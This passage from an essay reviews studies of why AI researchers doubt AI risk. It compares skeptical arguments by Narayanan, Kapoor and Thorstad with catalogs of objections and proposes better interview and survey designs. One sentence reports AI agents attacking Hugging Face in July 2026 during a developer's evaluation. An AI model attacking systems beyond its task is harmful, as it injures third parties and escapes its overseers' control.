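The question didn't specify a direction of change, so a researcher who had become more certain that AI risk is nonsense could truthfully report a lasting effect. It also didn't require any record of what the person had believed before, and people remember their past beliefs poorly. Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell got students to change an opinion, then asked what their opinion had been a week earlier. The students said it had been the same. Some of Gates's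 interviewees may therefore have changed their minds and answered no.

Gates could have dealt with most of these problems by first asking everyone who agreed to an interview for a few numerical estimates, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Gates could then have interviewed a random half in February or March, asked everyone for their estimates again in July, and interviewed the other half in August. News about AI would have affected both groups, so the difference between their July estimates would have been the effect of the interview. With about 41 people in each group, though, a difference of less than about 22 percentage points in any yes-or-no answer would be hard to tell from chance.

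A simpler comparison would have been to interview some researchers for an hour about another topic, such as computer chips, and later ask them the same question about lasting effects. If 30 percent had said yes, at most about 21 points of Gates's 51 percent would have been specific to AI risk.

### Two developed skeptical positions and the catalogs

Interviews and surveys may also miss reasons that take a long time to explain. One way to check is to break skeptics' detailed published arguments into premises and look for each premise in the catalogs of objections.

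In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They contrast this with visions of AI that "treat it akin to a separate species" (reprinted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products and people's adoption of them, and say each has its own pace. They expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what AI can do, because of institutions, organizations and regulation. In slides of the same title, Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products, and argues that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommend resilience, or society's ability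 to withstand shocks, as the main approach to catastrophic risk.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes a different part of the case, the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. According to Harris's *Summary* of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, the reasoning behind the claim is that each round of improvement leaves the system better at making the next. Thorstad argues that the necessary growth assumptions lack support. If each round makes a system 10 percent better, it is about 117 times as good after 50 rounds (1.1⁵⁰). But if the gain halves each round, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the system never becomes more than about 21 percent better. Both systems improve themselves, so evidence of self-improvement alone doesn't show which kind of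 growth to expect.

Thorstad has separately argued that a high level of existential risk can make reducing it less valuable. Suppose humanity has the same chance r of going extinct in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20 percent, this is 4v. Removing all the risk from this century alone raises it to 5v, a gain of only v, because the risk returns afterwards. The gain is v whatever r is. If the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer, the gain is far larger. Many people worried about AI believe this, so the disagreement is as much about what comes after AI as about AI itself.

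The table compares nine premises from these two positions with the interviews, surveys and lists.

| Premise | Nearest match in the catalogs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI is like electricity, not a separate species | Field's statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals; AI Impacts' point that smarter species don't always dominate | Distorted |
| Adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind ability | One of Trötzmüller's interviewees said that building advanced AI would need physical resources and human cooperation | Missing |
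| Test scores don't show usefulness | Six of Gates's interviewees said the field cares too much about benchmarks or performance | Distorted |
| Superintelligence is incoherent as usually conceived | "AGI will never come"; "intelligence brings little power" | Distorted |
| Resilience should guide policy on catastrophic risk | The human frailty argument, in part | Missing |
| Returns to self-improvement may shrink | Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees; technical doubts in 16 of Field's 25 interviews | Contained |
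| Defenders of rapid growth haven't supported their assumptions | Demands for evidence, which one list groups with errors | Distorted |
| Steady risk makes reducing it this century less valuable | None | Missing |
| Poverty, disease and authoritarianism should come first | "Other risks matter more", in almost every source | Contained |

The catalogs contain the two premises that a person can state in a sentence. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees doubted that an AI slightly smarter than people would "automatically" become a billion times smarter. The Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* presents Thorstad's case for working on present problems in terms that many interviewees would recognize.

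The distortions mostly come from recording a skeptic's premise as a position in a debate about what AI systems will be like. AI Impacts' point that elephants don't dominate beetles relies on comparing AI to a species, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Field's questionnaire would have given them a similar problem, because someone who considers superintelligence an incoherent idea has no good answer to whether AGI is too far away to worry about. Answering either 1 or 5 would misrepresent their view.

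The missing premises have clearer explanations. Trötzmüller deliberately left out general arguments about longtermism, which excluded Thorstad's point about the value of reducing risk. A claim about which policy is best doesn't naturally belong in a list of objections to the claim that AI is dangerous. The absence of slow adoption is more surprising. Gates asked 95 people what the world would look like in 50 or more years, so they could have mentioned how slowly institutions change, yet this isn't among the common reasons for rejecting either of Gates's arguments. A likely explanation is that both arguments start with a highly intelligent system already in charge of a company, so an interviewee who accepts that starting point has skipped the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay.

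Later evidence also partly supports the premise that adoption is slow. Companies' profits have changed much less than AI's test scores. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a developer's own evaluation, so no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. Institutional caution protects people better from harm by AI products than from what happens in the laboratory.

This comparison covers only two positions, and another reader might judge some matches differently. Most of the catalogs also predate Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, so they couldn't have drawn on it. Still, answering every objection in Trötzmüller and Gates's interactive guide would leave much of both positions unanswered. Reading skepticism's best defenders as well as the catalogs would give a better sense of how strong the case for it is.

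### Better designs

Before presenting any argument, an interviewer could ask how likely the person thinks an AI catastrophe is, and why. Reasons given at this stage can't be reactions to the wording of an argument. The interviewer would then make the case for risk and ask again, and the analysts would count the two sets of reasons separately. Gates partly did this by opening with a question about the biggest risks, but nobody asked at that point why people weren't worried about a catastrophe.

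People could also think aloud while they read the argument. Psychologists who compared methods found that people forget or invent a good deal when they report their thoughts afterwards. With skeptics who already know the subject, such as those Trötzmüller interviewed, an interviewer could follow Petitmengin and colleagues and ask about a particular occasion, such as the last time the person heard someone worry about AI. Asking for a memory is more likely to bring out an answer like "my supervisor rolled his eyes" than asking whether an argument is valid.

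A better study would use some interviewers who think the risk is serious and some who don't, give them all the same script, and assign interviewees to them at random. If researchers raise an objection twice as often with one kind of interviewer, some of those objections are due to the interviewer. The study would need a larger sample than Gates had, because with 97 people split evenly, only differences of more than about 20 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance.

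Two people should then tag every answer without knowing who gave it or what else the person said, and the study should publish how often they agreed. Raw percentage agreement is misleading for rare objections. Two taggers who each applied the misuse tag to 17 of Gates's 97 interviewees at random would agree about 71 percent of the time, because both would leave most people untagged. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Agreement of 90 percent on the misuse tag would give a kappa of about 0.65 ((0.90 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71)), which is respectable but leaves room for many disputed cases. Anyone could do this with the published transcripts.

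An interviewer can look for a crux by asking whether the person's view would change if someone answered the objection, as Trötzmüller did with the interviewee whose conclusion depended on timelines. But people can be wrong when they predict how something would affect their own judgment. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students who read a story without a certain vivid passage predicted that it would have increased the story's emotional impact, yet the passage made no difference to students who did read it.

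A more direct and reliable test would randomly assign researchers who say that people can always switch AI off to read either a strong reply to that objection or a strong reply to one they didn't raise. If both groups' estimates of the risk move equally, the off switch probably wasn't their reason. Field's reading experiment was similar, but he gave out the texts without regard to participants' objections.

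The method that Morris and colleagues used for homes and movies could also work here. Each researcher would rate how worried they would be in, say, 40 short scenarios that vary the date of AGI, the quality of human oversight, whether the system acts on its own goals and how many rivals are racing to build it. Analysts could calculate which features affected each person's ratings and compare them with the reasons that person gives. If someone cites oversight but their worry changes only with the date, their objection is about timelines, even if they don't realize it.

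Measuring social reasons requires a method that lets people admit them safely. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would be embarrassed if colleagues saw me worrying about AI risk." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement, and nobody can tell which people they were. The estimates are imprecise, so a study would need many hundreds of respondents. AI Impacts' surveys have that many, but the interview studies do not.
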